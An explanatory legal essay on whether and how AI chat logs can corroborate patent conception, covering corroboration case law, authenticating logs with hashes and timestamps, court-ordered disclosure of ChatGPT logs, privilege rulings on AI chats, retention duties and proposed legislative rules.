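American courts do not accept an inventor's word alone about when she conceived an invention. She needs corroboration, meaning independent evidence that supports her account, even if the judge finds her completely credible. This requirement is meant to prevent fraud. Courts apply a "rule of reason", weighing all the relevant evidence together without a fixed formula, but some of it must come from a source other than the inventor.

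A signed and witnessed laboratory notebook met this test well. In the usual practice, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana, the witness reads the entry soon after the inventor writes it, confirms that he understands it, and signs and dates it. The witness should be familiar with the work but should not be a co-inventor, whose signature would be self-serving. A technician who helped build the invention but not conceive it is a good choice. Burgy and colleagues add that the notebook should be permanent and continuous, with no skipped space, which makes it hard to insert an entry later. They also mention letters, grant applications and purchase orders as useful evidence of a date.

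A witness does not need to know every detail. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that in *Dionex v. Agilent*, co-workers had seen a successful prototype but did not know its exact configuration. The Federal Circuit accepted their testimony, together with a document depicting the prototype, because they knew enough to tell that it performed every step of the disputed invention.

Electronic records without a witness did much worse in the Federal Circuit's *Apator Miitors ApS v. Kamstrup A/S* (2018). Apator had filed for its patent on an ultrasonic meter on 12 April 2010. Someone else's application threatened the patent because it took effect eighteen days earlier, on 25 March. To prove that he had conceived the meter before that date, the inventor, Jens Drachmann, produced emails from 15 February and 22 March. They mentioned a "sample" and a "presentation" but didn't identify any attached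 file or its contents. His drawings had a "modified" date of January 2012, but he said his way of naming files proved they were older.

The court called this a "catch-22" because the emails and drawings were supposed to support Drachmann's testimony, but only that testimony showed what he had attached and when he had made the drawings. The judges added that an inventor's unwitnessed notebook, email or drawing cannot corroborate his testimony by itself, though it can help alongside stronger evidence. Apator had to prove the earlier date, so it did not matter that the other side had offered no evidence to contradict him.

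### How a chat log compares with a notebook

A chat log records the time and exact words better than a notebook does, but it is worse evidence of almost everything that depends on a person.

| Feature | Witnessed notebook | Chat log |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The inventor and the witness write it | The provider's servers record it |
| Completeness | What the inventor chose to write down | The whole conversation, but not her other chats, her thoughts or her laboratory work |
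| Identity | Handwriting and signatures | An account, which several people may share |
| Editing and deletion | Hard to hide on bound pages | The user can delete chats and, on some services, rewrite earlier prompts |
| Copies | A court can inspect the original book | An exported file is often ordinary text that anyone can alter |
| Model version | Not relevant | Often missing |
| Human witness | A colleague who read and understood the entry | None |

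Some gaps in a chat log come from the provider's settings. McDonald Hopkins' *AI-assisted inventions* warns that some systems delete sessions automatically and that a provider may not record which version of a model produced an answer. Without that record, nobody can later test whether the model tends to propose the same coating to anyone who asks. The law firm recommends contracts that require providers to keep session data for the life of the patent and to supply logs in a form that reveals tampering.

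Even an undamaged log may not show who first had an idea, because some chatbots draw on a user's earlier conversations or uploaded files. If the engineer described the coating in January and the model repeated it in March, the March log alone would make her idea look like the model's.

No court appears to have decided whether a provider's record can replace a human witness. The engineer can argue that her log avoids both of Drachmann's problems, because the log itself describes the coating and the provider recorded the time. In *Price v. Symsek* (1993), the Federal Circuit held that the contents of a physical exhibit need no corroboration, because the judges can examine it themselves. A competitor would answer that a prompt is still the inventor's own unwitnessed writing, and that the court in *Apator* treated emails no better than notebooks.

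The wording of *Apator* supports the competitor. But the rule exists to prevent fraud, and an inventor who cannot change the date or text of a chat has much less opportunity for it. The engineer can easily avoid the dispute by asking a colleague to read, sign and date a printout of the chat on the same day.

### Authenticating a log

A party relying on a chat log has to show that it is authentic before a court will consider what it proves. Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that an item is what the party says it is. This threshold is low, and the engineer might meet it by testifying that she recognises her own conversation.

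Rule 902 lets her use written certificates instead of a live witness if she gives the other side notice and a chance to inspect the material. Two provisions added in 2017 suit chat logs. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify that a record comes from an electronic system that produces accurate results, so an employee of the chatbot provider could certify the record of her account. Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify that a copy of electronic data matches the original, usually by comparing hash values.

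A hash value is a short string that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The widely used SHA-256 method produces a string of 64 characters. Changing a single comma in the log gives a completely different string. If the engineer's exported file has the same hash value in 2031 as it had in 2026, the text has not changed. This helps only if she can prove what the value was in 2026, because she could have edited the file later and calculated a new one.

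A trusted timestamp supplies that proof:

1. The engineer calculates the hash value of the exported chat.
2. She sends the value, but not the chat, to a timestamping service.
3. The service adds the time and signs both with a secret digital key.
4. Anyone can later use the service's public key to check the signature, and can recalculate the hash value from the file.

The chat stays confidential because nobody can work out its text from the hash value. If the file's hash value matches the stamped one, the file existed by the time on the stamp. The stamp does not establish who wrote the text or that the export was faithful. Whoever stamped the file could have altered it before calculating the hash value, so a certified copy from the provider is better evidence of the conversation itself. The same person could also stamp thirty files, each describing a different coating, and later produce only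 the one that worked, so a court should ask to see everything that person stamped.

Authentication does not replace corroboration. A certificate can establish that someone using the engineer's account typed certain words at 9:02, but not that she typed them or that they were true. If she offers her own earlier statement to prove what it asserts, she must also address the rule against hearsay.

### When the idea existed and who supplied it

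An authentic log can show the date of an idea and still hurt the case of the person who kept it. An experiment by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, shows how this can happen. According to R&D World's *When AI does the inventing, the patent system doesn't want to know*, the companies connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory, where it designed and ran more than 36,000 protein-synthesis experiments over six months. The cost fell 40% below the previous benchmark, set by a Stanford laboratory.

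Before GPT-5 had access to the internet or to the Stanford team's preprint, it proposed a change of reagent that turned out to be central to that team's work too. Nobody filed a patent, but a dated log could show that the proposal did not come from reading the preprint. The log would also show that the model made the proposal, which would not help anyone trying to name a human inventor. Ginkgo's co-founder Reshma Shetty told R&D World that people had improved the quality of the reagents and decided when to show the model the preprint. A record of the model's prompts and answers might not include much of that work.

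Three invented versions of the battery engineer's chat on 3 March show how much depends on the order of the messages.

The engineer describes the coating first. At 9:02 she writes that she plans to coat the separator with 300-nanometre zirconia particles in a cellulose binder by drawing the film through a bath, and she asks what could go wrong. The model's reply, at 9:03, is that the particles may clump and that she should stir the bath for longer.

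**The model describes the coating first.** At 9:02 she asks how to keep a battery separator from shrinking when hot. At 9:03 the model lists thirty coatings. Number 17 is the same zirconia coating, with its particle size, its binder and instructions for making and applying it. At 9:10 she replies, "Number 17 looks best. I'll order the powder today."

**She has a rough idea and the model completes it.** At 9:02 she writes that she would like "some hard mineral layer, a few micrometres thick", applied by drawing the film through a bath. At 9:03 the model names zirconia, the particle size and the binder. At 9:05 she answers, "Yes, that's what I had in mind."

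The table assumes that the log is authentic, that the engineer typed the prompts, and that claim 3 covers the bath.

| Log | Claim 1: the coating | Claim 2: the thickness range | Claim 3: the method of application |
|---|---|---|---|
| She describes the coating first | Strong evidence that she had the complete idea by 9:02 | No evidence, because the chat contains no thickness | Strong evidence that she had the method by 9:02 |
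| The model describes it first | Strong evidence that the model supplied the idea and that she had accepted it by 9:10 | Some evidence that the range did not come from this chat | No evidence of her method, so she must prove her earlier idea in another way |
| She has a rough idea and the model completes it | Disputed, because her prompt describes a type of coating and not this one | Evidence of a rough guess, not of the range she later found | Strong evidence that she had the method by 9:02 |

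Even the strongest log for her shows only that this model did not give her the coating in this conversation. She could have got it from another chatbot an hour earlier. A competitor would ask for her other chatbot accounts, and a colleague might claim the idea was his. Her position would be much safer if her notes or messages from the weeks before showed the idea developing.

If the model described the coating first, both sides of the unsettled question about conception can use the log. On the adoption view, the log supports her because her message at 9:10 shows when she settled on a definite and complete idea. On the origination view, the model's answer at 9:03 shows that she had nothing left to conceive. Authenticating the log cannot resolve this disagreement, because both sides agree about what happened.

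In the ambiguous log, her remark that she had the coating in mind is weak evidence. She wrote it after reading the answer, and the corroboration rule is meant to exclude such unsupported statements. A sketch from the previous day with the word "zirconia" on it would change the result. The same log is good evidence for claim 3, because she mentioned the bath before the model's first response.

None of the logs proves that she conceived claim 2, so she needs dated measurements from the April tests and a technician who saw them. If she had asked the chatbot to analyse the measurements, she would also have to show whether she or the model identified the range.

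### Writing a plan before the prompt

Many lawyers tell inventors to create better evidence as they work. Bloomberg Law's *R&D Recordkeeping Is Best Remedy for New AI Invention Guidance* (2024) advised companies to keep their prompts together with records of meetings, decisions and feedback. It was written under the "significant contribution" test, which the USPTO has since withdrawn. Barnes & Thornburg's *All AI Patent Assistance Is Not Created Equal* gives similar advice under the 2025 guidance, recommending a record of the prompts, the outputs, the modifications and the reasons for them. The 2025 guidance does not require inventors to keep any such records.

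Sterne Kessler proposes a more formal routine with three documents. Before using AI, a scientist writes a "conception report" that answers questions about the product she wants, the problem she will give the AI, and her limits and design criteria. During the work, she records the prompts, answers and decisions in a "work report". When she asks the company to file a patent application, she attaches both reports to a form that explains which results she rejected, how she tested the one she chose, and what she expects to learn in the next twelve months.

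The first document's name is misleading, because a scientist can answer every question in it without having conceived anything. A product goal, a problem and a list of criteria make a research plan, and the USPTO repeats in its 2025 guidance that a plan is not conception. It adds that an inventor who cannot describe the invention with particularity cannot objectively prove that she had a complete mental picture of it.

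A report that mentioned only a non-shrinking separator would therefore not help the battery engineer with claim 1. It could even hurt her, since a competitor could point out that she had no coating in mind an hour before the chat. A report that described her bath in detail would be valuable for claim 3. The list omits the most useful question, which is what specific solution, if any, the scientist already has in mind.

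A court could reasonably question a plan that someone wrote to support a future claim of inventorship, because the plan is self-serving and a company can have a lawyer draft a template full of phrases from the case law. But inventors kept witnessed notebooks for the same purpose, and courts accepted them. Someone who writes her plan before the model answers also cannot tailor it to that answer, unless she has already consulted another model.

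The plan's weight as evidence should depend on its details. It is good evidence that a feature in a later claim came from her if it names the feature, has an independent date and is signed by a colleague who understood it. It deserves almost no weight if it contains only the company's standard sentences about human judgement.

Sterne Kessler's suggestion of a minimum number of AI iterations is less convincing. The firm suggests that companies require perhaps five or ten before a scientist may request a patent filing, so that scientists explore the problem and shape the result instead of accepting the first answer. But one prompt that supplies the missing binder may contribute much more to an invention than ten requests to "try again", which contribute nothing. Scientists will also run iterations just to meet the requirement, and a competitor who obtained the policy could argue that this was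 the only reason for them.

Records of why a scientist chose one answer over another are more useful. McDonald Hopkins recommends them especially for designers, whose decisions about appearance are the inventive act in a design patent. These records would help the battery engineer more in Germany, where selecting from an AI system's results may count toward inventorship, than in the United States under the origination view.

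### The case for keeping less

Sterne Kessler also gives an argument against keeping a full log. In a US district court, a challenger has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that a patent names the wrong inventors, and a detailed record of prompts may be the best evidence available. The firm suggests a general policy of keeping some data but perhaps not all, such as how many results the system returned, how many iterations the scientist needed and how she chose the final result. It admits that a policy of keeping no prompts could look bad.

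This advice makes sense only if the engineer will always be the one defending herself. If she accuses the rival of derivation, she bears the burden of proof and could lose the dispute because prompts are missing. If an assistant claims that he should be named on the patent, he bears the burden, but without the prompts she would lose the easiest way to show that he came late to the idea. Nobody can know on 3 March which dispute will arise.

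Deleting the log may also fail to remove the evidence. The law firm McDonald Hopkins expects opposing lawyers to recover prompt histories and session logs with forensic tools, and thinks this will probably cancel out any advantage of having kept nothing. That prediction is too confident for data that a provider has really erased, but copies can remain with colleagues, in shared links or in exported files. A summary that mentions ten iterations and careful human selection would look much worse if one of those copies showed that the model had named the coating in its first answer.

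A full, honest record is the best protection against rivals and colleagues for an inventor who supplied the important features. It is riskier for someone who accepted a complete answer from an AI. She is safer limiting the patent claims to what she added, since leaving chats out of the record does not change who supplied which features.

### What courts have done with such records

As of early December 2026, there is no known US patent decision in which a court used someone's AI prompts to prove or disprove conception. McDonald Hopkins notes that courts have not yet set the standards of evidence for AI-assisted work. The closest examples come from a contract dispute and Stephen Thaler's own statements.

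Alston & Bird's *Your AI Chats May Be Used Against You* describes the contract dispute between a company and a video game business it had acquired. The court compared three strategies in the ChatGPT logs of the parent company's chief executive with the executive's later actions, which included locking the subsidiary out of the channels it needed to release its next game. Partly on the basis of the logs, the court found that the parent company had broken its contract. It ordered the company to reinstate the subsidiary's chief executive and extended a sales deadline by more than eight months.

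Conception, like intent, is a state of mind, so a patent court could also use prompts as evidence, by comparing what a person wrote to the model with what she later claimed. This would be harder than in the contract dispute. A plan followed by matching conduct is good evidence of intent, but a prompt that matches a patent claim proves little about who had the idea unless the court also knows what was in the model's earlier replies.

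Thaler's case shows how earlier statements about a machine's role can count against a later claim of human inventorship. When Thaler named himself as inventor on his second British application for the container, the patent office's hearing officer, Andrew Bushell, refused to accept what he called a "change of mind". Bushell found "clear evidence on file" that Thaler had never believed he was the inventor, according to IPKat. The High Court also rejected the designation, though it accepted that Thaler's belief might have changed.

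Thaler had made his statements formally and repeated them for years. A competitor might try to use a casual message against the battery engineer in the same way, such as one thanking the chatbot for its "brilliant idea". But people often thank chatbots out of politeness, and an inventor can be wrong about who legally counts as an inventor. A court would learn more by checking whether each feature of the claim first appeared in her prompts or in the model's answers.

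## Secrecy, disclosure in court and formal status for chat logs

A court can compare the battery engineer's prompts with her patent claims only if someone produces the chat. In American litigation, each side has broad access to the other's documents, so a competitor may years later read what she typed in private on 3 March 2026.

### Who can demand a chat log

The simplest way to get a chat log is to ask the user for it. If the engineer sues a competitor, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let the competitor request any unprivileged document that is relevant to the dispute and proportionate to its importance. If he argues that no human conceived claim 1, her chats about coatings are plainly relevant, and she must hand over whatever she can get from her account.

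He could instead subpoena the chatbot's provider, which is most useful if she has deleted the chat or he doubts that her copy is complete. This is harder, partly because judges usually expect him to seek the chat from the engineer first. The federal Stored Communications Act generally stops email providers from giving messages to private litigants without the user's consent, and it may protect some chats as well.

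Judges often issue a protective order that limits who may read confidential material and what they may do with it. Because those readers must keep the material secret, handing over a chat under such an order does not make the invention public.

Expert witnesses may have to disclose their prompts too. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert's team used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed. The judge held that the other side was entitled to the prompts because they were part of the basis for her opinions, but nobody had kept a complete record. The same reasoning should apply to an expert who prompts an old model to show that the engineer's coating was obvious, so he should expect to hand over every answer, including those that don't name zirconia.

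### The orders to keep and hand over ChatGPT conversations

The largest dispute over chat logs is about copyright. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for using their articles to build AI systems, and they want ChatGPT's logs to find out how often it reproduces those articles. In January 2025 they complained that OpenAI was deleting conversations. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang at first refused to order the company to keep them all.

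Judge Wang changed course on 13 May 2025. Her order in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) required OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" from then on. It covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and chats that privacy laws might require it to delete. OpenAI objected on 3 June in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), calling the order "sweeping, unprecedented" and a threat to the privacy of hundreds of millions of users. District Judge Sidney Stein left the order in place on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it permissible to infer that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

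OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats lasted about four and a half months. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October, ended it as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the chats it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep saving chats from accounts linked to websites that the news organisations had named.

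The duty to hand over logs is separate from the duty to keep them, and it led to its own series of orders. On 7 November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying information from 20 million consumer ChatGPT logs and give them to the news organisations. She reasoned that this and the existing protective order would protect users' privacy. OpenAI had proposed to search the logs and produce only conversations involving the plaintiffs' work, but Stein rejected that on 5 January 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

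Two months later, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce two more collections, of 78 million and 10 million logs, and to agree with the plaintiffs on how to de-identify them, according to an order quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that these 88 million logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text. The orders cover 108 million logs in all.

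The two sides still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed. In a motion of 9 July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse the company of deleting or compressing billions of conversations, replacing millions of the logs they had asked for, and blacking out so much of the rest that the sample became unusable. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reported that day that OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. No ruling on the motion is known as of early December 2026.

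The orders have limited importance for inventors, despite the number of chats involved. None of them covers the engineer's chat of March 2026. If an American inventor deleted a ChatGPT conversation in July 2025, however, a copy may still exist among the chats OpenAI set aside. The 108 million logs may well contain other people's unpatented ideas, since removing a user's name leaves technical details such as a coating recipe in place. But the lawyers and experts reading the logs are bound by a protective order and are looking for newspaper articles.

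### Are chats with an AI system privileged?

American law lets people withhold some relevant documents. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. Work-product protection covers material prepared because of a lawsuit, and the other side can overcome it only by showing a strong need. In 2026 courts began to decide whether either covers chats with an AI system.

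Rakoff (2026) was the first to reject both, in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive whom prosecutors accused of defrauding investors of more than $150 million, learned that he was the target of an investigation and used Anthropic's Claude to work out possible defences. His lawyers had not told him to. FBI agents later seized about thirty-one documents recording the chats.

Rakoff gave three reasons for denying attorney-client privilege. Claude is not a lawyer. The chats were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. And Heppner had not gone to Claude for legal advice, which Claude says it cannot give. Sending the chats to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were not work product either, because Heppner had not prepared them at a lawyer's request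 and they did not reflect his lawyers' strategy. Rakoff left open the possibility that Claude would have counted as a lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed Heppner to use it.

Other courts have protected the chats of people who represent themselves. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his ruling from the bench, a federal magistrate judge in Michigan decided *Warner v. Gilbarco*. The defendants wanted everything about Ms Warner's use of AI tools in her case. *An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* reports that she replied that they "cannot discover what I think", and the judge agreed. According to Midpage's *AI on Trial in New York*, the judge reasoned that a person loses work-product protection by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one. Typing into an AI program is not such a disclosure, because AI programs "are tools, not persons".

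In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado took the same view in March but made the plaintiff reveal which AI tool he had used. It also barred both sides from entering each other's confidential documents into any AI tool unless the provider's contract prohibited training on them, restricted their disclosure and let the user delete them. Midpage, which sells AI software to lawyers, notes that this excludes most consumer chatbots.

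In *Assini v Hayward*, decided on 4 June, a trial judge of the New York Supreme Court in Nassau County quashed a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented defendant's prompts, uploads and answers about the case (Fischer, 2026). She followed *Morgan*, which she found more persuasive than *Heppner*. *Assini* is the closest of these rulings to a competitor's attempt to get an inventor's chats from the provider, but other courts do not have to follow it.

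The Texas Business Court protected a plaintiff's ChatGPT logs in *Tate Group v. Legacy* but ordered the plaintiff to disclose which evidence and other case materials it had shared with ChatGPT, according to Spencer Fane's *Courts Begin Shielding AI Prompts and Outputs from Discovery*. By contrast, on 16 June a Massachusetts judge in *Shealy v. Seaside* ordered the production of AI documents that the plaintiff's romantic partner had made without a lawyer, according to Costello and Tierney's *Lessons from Shealy v. Seaside* (2026). The judge also suggested, without deciding, that a party's own chats might not be protected either.

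The courts that disagreed with Rakoff about work product have the better argument in civil cases. Federal Rule 26(b)(3) protects documents prepared "by or for another party or its representative", which includes a party who writes them herself. Rakoff was deciding a criminal case, to which that rule does not apply. His view of attorney-client privilege is harder to fault, because a chatbot owes its user none of a lawyer's duties. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends him on that point.

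None of these tests protects the engineer's chat of 3 March, because she was not consulting a lawyer and had no lawsuit in mind. The disagreement matters for her later chats. If a competitor writes in 2031 that her patent is invalid and she asks a chatbot how weak claim 1 is, a court that follows *Heppner* could let the competitor read the answer unless her lawyer had told her to ask.

An invention report that she sends to her company's lawyers is safer. In *In re Spalding* (2000), the Federal Circuit held that such a report is privileged if its purpose is to get legal advice. But attaching the chat to the report does not protect the original from disclosure, just as Heppner could not protect his chats by forwarding them. If she relies on part of a privileged document to prove conception, a court will usually make her produce the rest on that subject.

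Rakoff's finding that a consumer chat is not confidential does not make the chat public under American patent law, because people in the field still have no way to find it. The finding could help a challenger more in Europe, by supporting the argument that the provider had no duty of secrecy.

### When an inventor has to keep her chats

The duty to preserve evidence begins when a person can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. From then on, the engineer must switch off automatic deletion for relevant chats and export copies, and her company must tell colleagues to do the same. An inventor who is planning to sue often has this duty before her opponent does.

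Rule 37(e) sets the penalties for losing electronic evidence in federal court. It applies if someone failed to take reasonable steps to keep the evidence and nobody can restore or replace it, so she may avoid penalties if the provider has a full copy. If the loss harms the other side, the judge can order only what is needed to repair that harm. To impose the severe penalties, the judge must find that she meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the lost chat was unfavourable to her, tell the jury to presume so, or decide the case against her. For claim 1, the court could treat it as established that the chatbot described the coating in full.

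Before a dispute is foreseeable, a company can choose how long to keep its chats. With a thirty-day limit, the engineer's chat would have been deleted on 2 April, before she had any reason to expect a dispute, and a court would have no ground to punish her for the deletion. If the chat mentioned her bath, she would also have lost her best evidence for claim 3.

A company's reason for choosing a retention limit can matter as much as the length of the limit. Rambus, which designed computer memory, adopted a document policy while it was preparing to sue manufacturers, and its employees destroyed papers on "shred days". In *Micron v. Rambus* (2011), the Federal Circuit upheld a finding that Rambus had destroyed evidence when litigation was foreseeable. The court distinguished this from following a long-standing schedule that serves ordinary business needs. In 2013 the trial court held that Rambus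 could not enforce the patents at issue against Micron. A company that shortens its retention period the week before it sends a warning letter risks the same result.

Some companies arrange for their AI provider to store no prompts or answers. Robinson (2026), in *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*, reports that the US Justice Department addressed such arrangements in a memorandum on 3 December. It tells prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its people and its AI systems did, and whether the company can justify storing nothing. The memorandum concerns corporate crime and creates no new duty to keep records. A patent judge could still reasonably ask for a similar justification, since a company that wrote down its business reason beforehand is easier to believe than one that first gives a reason during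 the lawsuit.

### Four possible rules

Legislatures could leave chat logs to the existing rules of evidence or give them a formal role in patent law.

| Rule | Main gain | Main cost | Who benefits | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence law | Judges weigh each log on its facts | Problems surface years after the grant | Parties who can afford a lawsuit | Delete chats early as a routine |
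| Applicants disclose AI use | Examiners hear of doubtful claims before granting them | Honest applicants give rivals an admission | Large firms, whose lawyers can word the statement | Put the same vague sentence in every application |
| Applicants keep logs but do not file them | Evidence survives until a dispute | Decades of storage and a risk of leaks | Large firms with archives | Brainstorm on an unrecorded account |
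| Sealed, timestamped logs create a presumption | Proof of a date becomes cheap | Courts may presume something false | Lone inventors at first, then firms that seal in bulk | Seal many ideas and reveal the one that worked |

In the United States, ordinary evidence law currently governs chat logs. It usefully lets a judge trust a log on when a message was sent but not on what the writer was thinking. However, it also rewards people for keeping few records. Deleting logs after thirty days helps an inventor who copied a complete answer from a chatbot more than one who worked out the idea herself, and the court cannot hold the deletion against either of them if it is a genuine routine.

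Abbott favoured disclosure of AI use, and Tappin, the British judge in Thaler's later case, suggested that lawmakers might consider requiring it. Asking applicants only whether they used AI would soon be useless, because almost all of them would say yes. It would be more useful to ask which features of each claim first appeared in a model's answer. Many inventors could not work that out afterwards, and a lone inventor who answered wrongly without a lawyer's help could be accused of deceiving the patent office.

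American examiners would also not know how to treat an honest reply that the coating came from the chatbot. Congress or the courts would have to choose between the adoption and origination views before disclosure could improve examination. Germany could introduce a disclosure requirement more easily, because a person there can admit that an AI system did most of the work and still count as the inventor.

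No legislature, court or commentator is known to have proposed a legal duty on applicants to keep their logs. McDonald Hopkins comes closest, advising companies to write such a duty into their contracts with providers. By analogy, a statute could require applicants to keep every chat that contributed to a claim until the patent expires, and to show it only to a court. This would remove the incentive to delete chats early without exposing trade secrets to the patent office.

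The OpenAI litigation suggests the problems that a duty to keep chat logs would cause. Keeping every log conflicted with users' wish to delete chats and with foreign privacy law, and the news organisations said OpenAI needed two and a half months to process 20 million logs for release. One applicant has far fewer chats, but a laboratory of AI agents may produce millions of messages a year. The penalty is also hard to set. If the engineer lost her patent over a missing log, the same rule could ruin a lone inventor who had done nothing wrong but whose account was closed or whose provider went bankrupt. Firms would ignore the duty if there were no penalty.

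A presumption based on sealed logs is also hypothetical, though governments have tried similar schemes for paper records. From 1969 to 2007 the USPTO ran a Disclosure Document Program, in which an inventor paid a small fee and the office kept her description for two years as evidence of when she had conceived the invention. France has long offered the Soleau envelope, a dated deposit that can help its owner prove she already had an invention when someone else applied to patent it. Neither type of deposit gives the inventor a patent or a filing date.

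A court could presume that a sealed chat log existed on its stamped date unless someone proved otherwise. That would help a lone inventor in a derivation case, who may have no colleague to witness her notebook. It would do little harm, since a reliable timestamp already proves nearly as much. But a court should not presume that the person who typed an idea also conceived it, because she could get the idea from one chatbot, type it into another as her own and seal only the second conversation.

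Lawmakers would go much further if they let the sealed date decide who gets the patent. That would partly revive the first-to-invent system, with sealed prompts proving the date of invention as notebooks once did. On the adoption view, the patent would go to whoever asked the chatbot first. If the rival had asked about separators on 20 February and sealed the answer, he could defeat the engineer even if she filed years before him and could not have known that he existed.

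Sealing in bulk would make this worse. Software can combine the hash values of many files in pairs, and repeat the process on the results until a single value stands for all of them. One timestamp on that value would cover the ten billion separator descriptions that a template can generate. The owner could later prove that a particular description was among them by revealing only that description and 34 hash values. A fee for each sealed idea would discourage bulk sealing, but would bring back much of the cost that makes a provisional application unattractive to a lone inventor.

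Private logs would do the most damage if they counted as prior art. A company could keep ten billion descriptions of inventions secret, wait for a competitor to patent one, and then produce the matching file to invalidate the patent. The competitor could not have read the file, and the public would have learned nothing from it. A pending patent application counts as prior art only if the patent office later makes it public, but a private log might never become public unless its owner found a use for it.
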